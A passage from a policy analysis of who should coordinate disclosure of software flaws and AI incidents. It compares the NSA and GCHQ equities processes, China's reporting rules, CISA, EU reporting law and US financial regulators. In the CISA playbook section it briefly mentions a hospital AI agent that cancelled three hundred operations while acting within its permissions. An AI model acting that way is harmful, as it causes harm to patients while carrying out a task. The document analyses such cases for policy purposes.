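The NSA's best-known defence is its 2015 statement that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, in products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the NSA had withheld others for national security reasons. Defenders of withholding flaws add that foreign agencies would go on collecting them even if the United States stopped, and that some of the intelligence gained by using them protects Americans from attack.

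The 91 per cent figure offers limited reassurance because it comes without a total, so the remaining 9 per cent could mean nine flaws or several hundred. It doesn't separate trivial flaws from dangerous ones, so an agency could reach 91 per cent while keeping all the dangerous ones. It also leaves out timing. Menn of Reuters reported in November 2015 that, according to current and former officials, the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. A measure that ignores timing could count EternalBlue as a disclosure, because the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it.

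The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since reported that agencies across the government disclosed 39 flaws through the equities process in 2023, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. It did not say how many flaws the agencies kept secret. The equities board meets about once a month, so it could not debate even a small share of Anthropic's 5,087 reports.

The argument for keeping flaws secret has probably weakened as well. It depends on nobody else finding them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found fewer than 6 per cent of them in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using different data, put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year. Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws, and Anthropic says it already sees more rediscoveries.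 If the board is weighing that risk properly, it should now be disclosing a larger share of flaws than it did in 2017, but nobody can tell from the published figures whether it is.

### Britain's public centre inside a spy agency

Britain accepted the conflict and tried to make it more visible. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The NCSC advises the public, helps victims of attacks and takes reports of flaws under its own name.

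In November 2018 GCHQ published its equities process, which it uses to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. It assumes at the start that it will disclose. A panel of technical experts considers any proposal to keep a flaw secret, and disputed cases go to a board with members from other departments. The NCSC's chief executive, whose job is defence, chairs the committee that oversees the process. GCHQ reviews each flaw it keeps at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises surveillance, can examine the decisions. The American process has no comparable outside judge, and its secretariat is inside the NSA.

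The NCSC has disclosed at least one very valuable flaw instead of keeping it secret. In May 2019 Microsoft credited it with reporting BlueKeep, a weakness in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Like EternalBlue, BlueKeep could have let an attack spread between machines without their users doing anything. Microsoft thought it serious enough to issue patches for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting five years before. The NCSC has also said it will not pass a victim's details to the data protection regulator without the victim's consent, which gives victims one less reason to stay silent.

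This is the best evidence that an intelligence agency can host a coordinator, but it is incomplete because GCHQ doesn't publish how many flaws it keeps secret. Its process also exempts flaws shared by an ally that has already made a similar decision, so a flaw that the NSA chose to keep secret could bypass the British board. And a foreign software maker still has to trust GCHQ, however helpful the NCSC's staff are.

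### China's compulsory reports

Since September 1, 2021, China has required a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix is ready, and forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Very few flaws have a patch within 48 hours, so the ministry usually learns of them while the product is still open to attack.

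In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso used Chinese government documents and websites to trace how the industry ministry, which is not a spy agency, shares vulnerability reports. They found that it passes them to China's national emergency response team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that the security ministry has access to the reports, but it does not show that any particular report was used in an attack. Microsoft said in its annual security report for 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new rules might be part of the reason, but the timing alone can't establish that.

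An older case gives more direct evidence of what happens when an intelligence service runs a public database. The security ministry operates the China National Vulnerability Database. In 2017, researchers at Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that the database usually published flaws faster than its American equivalent, taking 13 days on average compared with 33. But it was much slower to publish some dangerous flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were exploiting at the time. The researchers concluded that the ministry was probably holding these back while it assessed their value for spying. In 2018 they reported that the database's operators had since hidden the delays by altering the original publication dates of at least 267 flaws, a change that an innocent backlog would not explain well.

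The Alibaba Cloud case shows the effect on companies. On November 24, 2021, an engineer there followed standard coordinated disclosure practice by privately reporting a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. In December, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. It isn't clear that the 48-hour duty applied, since Log4j was not Alibaba's product. Other Chinese companies could easily conclude that they should tell the government first.

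Gold Eagle is voluntary, and nobody in Washington has proposed rules like these for it. American makers can report to each other, to CERT/CC or not at all. The comparison is still useful because the Chinese database's averages made it look well run, and outsiders found the problem only by comparing thousands of publication dates. Gold Eagle has not published data that would allow the same check.

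### The intelligence director's task force

In October 2026 President Trump put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been intelligence director since August. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force coordinates federal work on AI, reports to the president and the chief of staff, and is supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

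Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, said the task force would review how the government now learns of "breaches, hacks and other incidents" and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The limit to existing authorities suggests that new legal protection for companies that report incidents is not on the agenda. The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is around the start of February 2027. It also aims to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

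The task force doesn't check flaws or call maintainers, and Clayton's own office was in the middle of a 30 per cent staff cut when the Senate confirmed him, Nextgov/FCW reported. But the task force's recommendations could decide who does this coordination work. The members Reuters named include Bessent and Hegseth, whose departments are already involved in Gold Eagle, but nobody from CISA or its parent department.

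Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted CISA's absence from the task force the day after Trump's announcement. Four weeks later, experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. That worry seems fair, because CISA is the agency that already deals with operators in every critical sector. The task force can still consult CISA, but that wouldn't give CISA a say in the recommendations.

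The Justice Department has a closer connection to Clayton's task force. In November it set up a group to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that this group is also the department's main link to Clayton's task force. A company thinking of reporting an AI incident may wonder whether prosecutors will see the report, and public information neither confirms this nor rules it out.

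Clayton gained more authority in late November by becoming acting national cyber director, a post he will hold until the Senate confirms Davies, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a senior official said the jobs overlap, while a former CISA official thought the change could concentrate more power in the White House. The change also affects Gold Eagle, because intelligence officials now head two of the three offices that the Treasury must consult.

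Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have asked Clayton to bring in the civilian agencies. In October they had already pressed the administration for tougher security testing of AI models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their letter of November 17, which does not mention the NSA, urged the task force to convene CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories and industry (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wanted NIST to write the tests for defensive AI tools and CISA to speed up the use of those tools in places such as hospitals and utilities. They also asked for a plan setting out each agency's responsibilities, with milestones and the funding to meet them.

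## The case for a civilian cybersecurity agency

Cantwell and Rounds wanted CISA involved because it already works with the hospitals and utilities that most need help. Coordinating AI vulnerabilities and incidents fits CISA's mission better than any other federal agency's, but CISA had lost a third of its staff and spent much of 2026 trying to replace them. The case for CISA depends on whether that problem was temporary or is likely to recur at this kind of agency.

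### What a defensive agency can offer

CISA defends networks and does not spy. If a German maker of hospital scan viewers tells CISA about an unfixed flaw, the agency's only use for that information is to get the flaw fixed. CISA is not fully separate from spying, because it works closely with the NSA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, has a seat on the board that decides which flaws to keep secret, but the first people to read the report would have no reason to delay a fix.

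The agency also has contacts in many industries. According to Horizon, the agency coordinates risk assessments and security guidance across all 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. The forty products in the image-library case ranged from a phone's photo album to a scan viewer, so a host that knew only one industry would have struggled to find most of the makers.

Most of CISA's work is unclassified, so its staff can usually tell a maintainer why a fix is urgent, which an NSA analyst might not be allowed to do.

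CISA has few regulatory powers over companies. It used to enforce security rules at chemical plants, but Congress let that programme expire in July 2023. A maker that reports a flaw to CISA is therefore not reporting to the body that could fine it. But CISA can't force a slow maker to release a fix, so it has to rely on persuasion, as CERT/CC does.

### From US-CERT to CISA

Before the US government gave this work to a civilian agency, it tried law enforcement, housing the National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI from 1998. The centre was supposed to exchange warnings with industry, but in 2001 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that few industries were both sending warnings to the centre and receiving them.

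Congress moved most of the centre into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. That September the department set up US-CERT, a national response team, in partnership with CERT/CC, the university centre. US-CERT issued public warnings and helped federal agencies respond to attacks, while CERT/CC continued to coordinate with software makers about flaws. In November 2018 Congress turned the department's cybersecurity arm into CISA, a separate agency within the department. CISA retired the US-CERT name in 2023. The government has thus relied on CERT/CC to coordinate with software makers for more than 20 years, and Gold Eagle still does.

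### The tools CISA already has

CISA's most useful triage tool is probably its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, started in November 2021. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it or reduce the risk. In 2024, the CVE system recorded about 40,000 new flaws and CISA added fewer than 200 flaws to its catalogue, so a small security team can use it to decide what to fix first. But CISA lists flaws only after attackers have used them, so the catalogue would not have helped in the image-library case.

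CISA can also issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies, but not the military, the intelligence agencies or private companies. The directive that created the catalogue initially gave agencies two weeks to fix most newer flaws on it. The directives seem to have some effect, since the security-ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet the catalogue's deadlines. But an inspector general found in 2026 that government cyber directives "lack teeth", according to a headline beside Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

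CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 to work with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Verizon. Its first big test was the Log4j flaw that December. Members compared what they were seeing, and CISA kept a public list of affected products that makers and researchers could add to. A similar list might have helped identify some of the nine makers that the coordinator missed in the library case, though only after the flaw was public. The collaborative's government members include the NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command, so a company that joins because CISA is a civilian agency will still encounter intelligence officers there.

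### What the AI playbook asks for

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published a voluntary playbook on AI incidents and vulnerabilities in January 2025. The year before, CISA had run two exercises in which AI companies and officials worked through a simulated attack.

The playbook includes a checklist for companies that choose to report. It covers what happened, how the company noticed, which AI system was involved, what technical traces the attacker left, the effects and the company's response. Companies can mark how widely CISA may share the information. The playbook also cites the 2015 information-sharing law, which limits what the government may do with certain information that companies share.

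In return, CISA offers to check the report, compare it with what other agencies know, warn partners who may be at risk and help coordinate a fix. This could help a developer that has seen one strange attack and can't tell whether others have seen it too. But the playbook doesn't commit CISA to any deadline, so a company may wait weeks to hear anything useful after sharing its information.

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as one that endangers a system or its data "without lawful authority". This covers a stolen model or a poisoned training set. It probably doesn't cover the hospital agent that cancelled three hundred operations, because nobody broke in and the hospital had given the agent permission to change bookings. CISA could widen the definition, but its staff know more about intrusions than about software that does harm while working as configured.

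### An agency without a third of its staff

Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that more than a thousand people had left CISA, including many of its experts on AI security. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) put the number at nearly 1,000. Those who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about impending ransomware attacks. Such work depends heavily on personal contacts, which a new employee has to build from scratch.

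In August, a group of House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effect of the cuts, saying that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. That is a reasonable question about an agency that wants companies to share confidential information with it, although Democrats have an obvious interest in criticising the cuts.

CISA has also lacked stable leadership. By June it was on its third acting director, Nick Andersen. It had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*. A week before the nomination, Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that Andersen had won praise in the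 job but that the legal time limit on acting directors was running out.

Meanwhile, the agency's workload grew. The June executive order directed CISA to issue new directives, get defensive tools to rural hospitals and community banks, and help design the classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the order did not specify how CISA would staff the testing. At the time, the White House was asking Congress to cut the agency's budget.

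### The agency's reply

Andersen has insisted that CISA is ready. "You can just Control-F and search our name," Andersen told a conference in June, referring to how often the executive order mentions the agency. Those mentions show that the White House expects a lot from CISA, but not that CISA can do the work.

CISA's hiring plans are a better answer. Nextgov/FCW reported that in June the agency was filling 329 "mission-critical" jobs and expected to have made about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said it needed about 600 more people. By September 9 about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA was also setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In October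 it published a strategy that includes a yearlong review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

These plans are serious, but even 600 recruits would leave CISA with hundreds fewer people than it had before. CISA also doesn't work entirely in the open. Much of its output is public, but many of its new staff need security clearances before they can start.

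### Is the problem the model or the period?

The strongest reason to attribute CISA's weakness to present circumstances is that it has done this work before. It coordinated a large public response to the Log4j vulnerability in 2021 and still has the legal powers it had then. A president and Congress who wanted a strong CISA could fund one, although rebuilding its expertise would probably take years.

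But some of the trouble comes from CISA's place in the government. Its director serves at the president's pleasure, and in November 2020 Trump fired the first one, Christopher Krebs, after the agency contradicted his claims of election fraud. CISA also shares a department with immigration enforcement, and this affects the agency. A shutdown of the department helped delay CISA's incident-reporting rule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In October 2026 hackers said they had leaked the department's personnel records in response to its immigration policy, Nextgov/FCW reported. A foreign researcher who objects to that policy may not distinguish CISA, whose staff only defend networks, from the rest of the department.

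Any federal agency doing this work would depend to some extent on the president and Congress, so moving it to another department would not solve the problem. The NSA largely escaped steep staff cuts, but it lost leaders in what the Brennan Center called a politically motivated purge. The civilian agency's staff shortage is mostly specific to this period, but the ease with which one administration caused it is a weakness of giving the work to a federal agency. A law guaranteeing a minimum budget and a fixed term for the director would help, although neither would stop experienced people from resigning.

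### When companies have to report

Most companies that now report to CISA do so voluntarily and can stop if they get nothing in return. A legal duty to report would give CISA some power over these companies, which would weaken the argument that they have little to fear from the agency.

In 2022 Congress made reporting a legal duty by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Two attacks had shown how much the government depended on companies' goodwill. In December 2020 it learned of Russian spies' tampering with SolarWinds software largely because FireEye, a security firm that had been hacked, chose to speak up. In May 2021 ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that the company had not contacted CISA and that the FBI had brought the agency in. This counts against the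 civilian model, because CISA's purely defensive mission evidently did not persuade Colonial to call.

Under the 2022 law, covered organisations will have to report a qualifying cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. In return, regulators cannot punish a company solely on the basis of what it reports, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and it may pass what it learns from the subpoena to regulators or prosecutors. These rules give companies good reason to report early, but CISA must also share reports with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so companies have to trust those agencies too.

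Companies mainly feared the paperwork and breadth of the incident-reporting rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, which would have covered about 316,000 organisations by the agency's own estimate. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 note from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the main complaints, which concerned who must report, what counts as an incident, how fast reports are due and which records companies must keep. Companies also objected to duplication. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Federal News Network reported that in September Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

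CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the rule and sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and the government had not published the text. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

The rule will do little for two of the three kinds of report compared here. It covers incidents, so it would not apply to any of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers unless somebody used one in a serious attack. It would not cover most flaws in AI systems either. It may also miss AI incidents that involve no attacker. The new incident form that CISA released on November 9 has categories for malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders, and the case of the hospital's scheduling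 agent doesn't fit comfortably into any of them.

### Europe's reporting platform

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The American rule will start later and apply to organisations that suffer an attack, such as a hospital, rather than to makers such as the company that sold the hospital its scan viewer.

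*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from ENISA, the EU's civilian cybersecurity agency, sets out the reporting deadlines. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

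A product's maker uses an online platform run by ENISA to report to a national response team, usually in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and ENISA normally receives a copy at once. National teams also pass some information to enforcement authorities, which can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. This arrangement spreads the work among people who know their own country's companies, but it also links reporting to punishment much more closely than CISA's voluntary schemes do.

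Nobody had attacked users through the image library, so the law would have required no report. Suppose instead that on February 5 one of the thirty-one makers had found attackers exploiting the flaw in its European customers' products. That maker would have had to send an early warning by February 6 and a fuller notice by February 8. Officials in up to 27 countries would have learned of the flaw while the other makers were still working on their updates.

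### A central store of unfixed flaws

Security experts objected to that. In October 2023, 56 of them, from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro, signed an open letter against the draft law, according to the digital rights group EFF. The full text is in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The signatories warned that dozens of agencies would have access to a live database of unfixed flaws. Hackers might break into it, and governments might use the flaws for spying. Makers might also become less willing to hear from researchers if each report triggered official notices. The signatories also warned that a skilled attacker who learns only that a flaw exists may be able to reconstruct it.

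The fear of break-ins is realistic, because even a civilian agency with a purely defensive mission can be careless or unlucky. In January 2024 hackers used flaws in a remote-access product made by Ivanti to get into a CISA system that held security plans from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but it had to warn the plants of the possibility.

The signatories wanted lawmakers to drop the duty or require reports only after a fix was public. The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but added some safeguards:

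- The duty covers only flaws for which there is reliable evidence of use by a malicious actor without the system owner's permission. That leaves out researchers' good-faith tests, as the experts had asked, and most flaws that AI models find.
- In exceptional cases the national team that first receives a report may delay sharing it with other countries. ENISA then gets only partial information at the 72-hour stage, as ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.
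- ENISA must protect the platform and tell the national teams and the European Commission about any security incident that affects it. Users need an account with two-step login, and ENISA and its partners tested the platform's security before launch.

The restriction to exploited flaws is the most important of these, because it keeps the store much smaller. Some attackers will also already know about each flaw in it, although others may not. The power to delay is less reassuring, because a national team may use it when sharing would harm its own country's essential interests, which could protect an investigation or a spying operation. The law also appears to have no equivalent of the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted.

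Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that at launch the platform worked only in English and makers had to type each report into a web form because they could not send it automatically. The platform could not yet take voluntary reports, so researchers with unexploited flaws to report still had to go elsewhere. Organisations that support open-source projects don't have to report until December 2027.

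Europe has not solved the problem of duplication either. In August, the privacy lawyer Chatzitheodorou warned in *Four clocks, one incident* that one incident involving medical software could start four separate EU reporting deadlines. Authorities may judge everything the company says later against its first report, so its lawyers may put as little as possible into the 24-hour warning, even though other defenders most need detail at that stage.

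It is too early to know whether the system gets flaws fixed faster. ENISA upgraded the platform on November 4, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, but it does not appear to have published how many reports have come in. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028.

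## The case for the Treasury and financial regulators

Bank supervisors can order a company to fix its systems, which CISA and CERT/CC cannot do. The Treasury got the lead on Gold Eagle because its secretary was impatient and CISA was weak, but there are better arguments for a financial authority. Most of them apply only to banks, though, and supervisors' power to punish gives banks a reason to be careful about what they report.

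### What finance does well

Banks lose money when their security fails, so they spend heavily on it. Jamie Dimon told JPMorgan's shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees involved in the work. That is roughly as many people as CISA employed before its cuts. A bank like that can test and install a patch quickly, but most banks are much smaller and cannot do this alone.

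The industry also has experience of responding to attacks together. From late 2011 to mid-2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of 46 American financial companies with traffic, and the companies and the government had to share information about each new wave. The Treasury and industry groups later began the Hamilton series, exercises in which banks and officials work through a simulated attack.

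The exercises showed that a bank whose records had been destroyed might be unable to tell customers their balances. In response, the industry created Sheltered Harbor, under which banks store a protected copy of their account data each night in a standard format, so that another bank could restore the accounts.

Financial authorities reacted quickly to the new AI models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and on April 27 the Treasury gathered banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators to discuss cybersecurity, according to the department's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) describes two letters that New York's financial regulator sent on May 21 to the companies it supervises. One covered AI models that speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and the other,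 which was broader, covered what to do when the threat of attack is high. Sending letters is much easier than fixing flaws, but examiners can later ask each company how it responded.

### The Treasury advises and supervisors punish

The Treasury is the "sector risk management agency" for finance, which means it leads the government's work with that industry on security. It passes on warnings and organises exercises, but it does not inspect banks' computers or fine banks for leaving them unpatched.

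The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees 1,010 institutions, and the banks among them hold 67 per cent of all US bank assets, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Its roughly 2,000 examiners assess each bank's technology every 12 to 18 months and can require corrections. The agency can also issue public orders and fines, and examine some of the technology companies that serve banks.

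This power would help with the last phase of disclosure, when a fix exists but users have not installed it. A coordinator can only ask them to install it. But an examination every 12 to 18 months is too infrequent for a flaw that becomes public after 30 days, so the OCC would have to rely on the monitoring it does between examinations.

The same power can discourage reporting. In July 2019 a stranger emailed Capital One's address for security reports to warn that customer data seemed to be online. The bank found that an intruder had taken information on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. A year later the OCC fined it $80 million for failing to manage the risks of moving its systems to the cloud. The agency credited the bank for notifying customers and fixing the problem, but bank lawyers will give the fine more weight when they advise on reporting.

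The OCC is also a bureau of the Treasury, which makes the distinction less reassuring. By law, the Treasury secretary may not intervene in the OCC's enforcement cases. Neither that rule nor section 2(d) of the June executive order settles whether officials working on Gold Eagle could tell the OCC about a bank's unfixed flaw. Banks would probably want a written answer before reporting anything embarrassing.

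### The Treasury's tools

The Treasury does its security work through its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, which sends banks circulars with technical details of attacks and helps coordinate the response to serious ones. Since 2024 the Treasury has run Project Fortress, which offers banks an automated feed of threat information and encourages them to use CISA's free scans for known flaws. The feed can reach small banks without their own analysts, but the scanning depends on CISA.

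The Treasury also chairs the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee, which brings together 18 federal and state regulators. They receive classified briefings and coordinate their responses to attacks. In February 2026 the committee and an industry council produced shared terminology and risk-management guidance for banks' use of AI.

The committee is better at reaching agreement than at getting its members to act on it. In 2022 a joint group of regulators and companies recommended how regulators could better protect the data they collect from banks. Three years later, SIFMA (2025), which represents securities firms, and three other trade groups told Treasury Secretary Bessent that recent failures showed the regulators had not followed the advice. The Treasury does not appear to have published how many attacks its circulars and threat feed have stopped.

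### When banks must report

American banks have had to report serious incidents quickly since May 2022. A bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. That is a computer-security incident that has caused actual harm and has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, one of three things:

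- the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

A bank can notify its regulator by phone or email and doesn't have to include an analysis. A company that provides services to banks must warn each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. The regulators expected only about 150 notification incidents a year when they wrote the rule, so the paperwork should not overwhelm them.

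The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires much more. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must report "major" incidents. Broadly, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or passes at least two set thresholds, such as those for the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the cost. The company must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

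Suppose a bank uses one of the forty products in the image-library case to read photographed cheques. At 9 a.m. on Friday, February 5, it notices an attack, and at 3 p.m. it decides the attack is serious enough to report. A European bank must send its first notice by 7 p.m. that day, while an American bank has until 3 a.m. on Sunday.

American supervisors use these notices to see whether other banks are at risk and whether the affected bank needs help, which they can arrange, including through the Treasury. The OCC says its supervision teams respond to incidents and look for trends. European supervisors pass reports to EU financial authorities and, where relevant, to national response teams, and may send the company advice or anonymised information about similar threats.

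These are sensible uses, but neither law requires the supervisor to tell the two volunteers who maintain the image library. The user of a product files the report after an attack, so it would not have alerted the supervisor to the original flaw. DORA lets companies report serious threats voluntarily before any harm occurs, which could help a little. The American rule also lacks the 2022 incident-reporting law's protection against punishment based solely on a report.

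### The hack of the OCC's email

An intruder read emails at the OCC for 21 months, starting in about May 2023. The intruder used a service account, which is normally used by software rather than a person, and this one had administrator powers. The OCC did not notice until Microsoft alerted it on February 11, 2025, and it cut off the access the next day. SIFMA and the other trade groups say about 148,000 emails were exposed.

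The agency was slow to explain what had happened. On February 26 the OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector at this time". On April 8 the OCC (2025) called the breach a major incident and said the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Sagalow (2025) reports that many banks learned of the breach from the press.

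In an April 14 letter to bank chief executives, Hood said that technical details of the attack would go out through a Treasury circular, Project Fortress and the industry's sharing centre (OCC, 2025). The tools for warning banks existed, but two months after the discovery the OCC was still promising to use them.

The trade groups complained that the OCC had far exceeded the 36-hour limit it sets for banks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the rule covers disruption and a quiet theft of email might not have triggered it. But the banks had good reason to want a warning. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own vulnerabilities, and that the agency had not yet told them whether the intruder had obtained any.

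JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic information sharing with the OCC. Sagalow also listed Bank of America, but The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* said the bank was moving information to channels it considered safer. Citigroup, which was under an OCC order requiring closer supervision, kept sharing information as before. The OCC said its examiners inside the banks still had the access they needed.

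This is some of the best evidence on whether companies will share information with a financial authority, because it records what banks did rather than what they told a survey. Even banks with a legal duty to cooperate closed the electronic channel when they stopped trusting its security. Citigroup's position suggests that legal pressure kept some information flowing, but Gold Eagle is voluntary and cannot apply that pressure.

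In June the trade groups asked regulators to let banks keep their most sensitive data, including details of unfixed flaws, on their own systems. Examiners could read it there without copying it. That would make a regulator a less attractive target, and it seems workable for supervising one bank at a time. It would work less well for a clearinghouse, because it has to compare reports from many companies to find duplicates.

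The OCC has since hired outside firms to check its security and begun to align its controls with those it expects of banks. Its 2026 report also cites an April 2025 assessment that found no sophisticated intruders in its on-premises network. That is only partly reassuring, since the stolen emails were in Microsoft's cloud.

### The breach in November 2026

The Treasury has had its own breaches. In December 2024 it revealed that Chinese state hackers had entered its network through an outside supplier and reached unclassified documents and the computer of Janet Yellen, then the secretary.

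On November 24, 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) disclosed "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN collects the reports that banks must file about suspected money laundering. It took some systems offline and asked banks with urgent reports for law enforcement to call a hotline. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators had no evidence of a breach of FinCEN's main databases of bank reports and company owners. *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that FinCEN had not said what the intruder did reach and had given affected filers until December 30 to file.

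Like the OCC in February 2025, FinCEN disclosed its incident while still investigating. The severity of the breach is not yet clear, and the initial assurances may change, as the OCC's did.

A week later, on December 1, the heads of the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration and the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision testified to the House Financial Services Committee. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that all four said they were working to protect their systems. Jonathan Gould, who now heads the OCC, said it had hired a security chief and a technology chief from the banking industry and was looking critically at its public-facing portals. He also said the OCC drew on the Treasury's cybersecurity resources, though FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, had been breached a week earlier.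 Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators were taking the threat seriously. The officials described hiring, budgets and vigilance, but in Bracken's account they offered little that a bank could use to judge whether its data was safer.

### Hospitals, volunteers and AI developers

A financial authority has weaker contacts outside finance. In the image-library case, it might quickly reach the maker of a banking app but would have no special relationship with the maker of a hospital scan viewer. The Department of Health and Human Services leads security work with hospitals. The Treasury could ask that department or CISA for help, as it already does with Gold Eagle, but then the other agency would supply the contacts.

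Banks have influence over technology companies because they are large customers. In April 2025 JPMorgan's security chief, Patrick Opet, published an open letter urging software suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out new features. If a supplier fixes a product to keep a bank's business, hospitals that use the same product benefit too.

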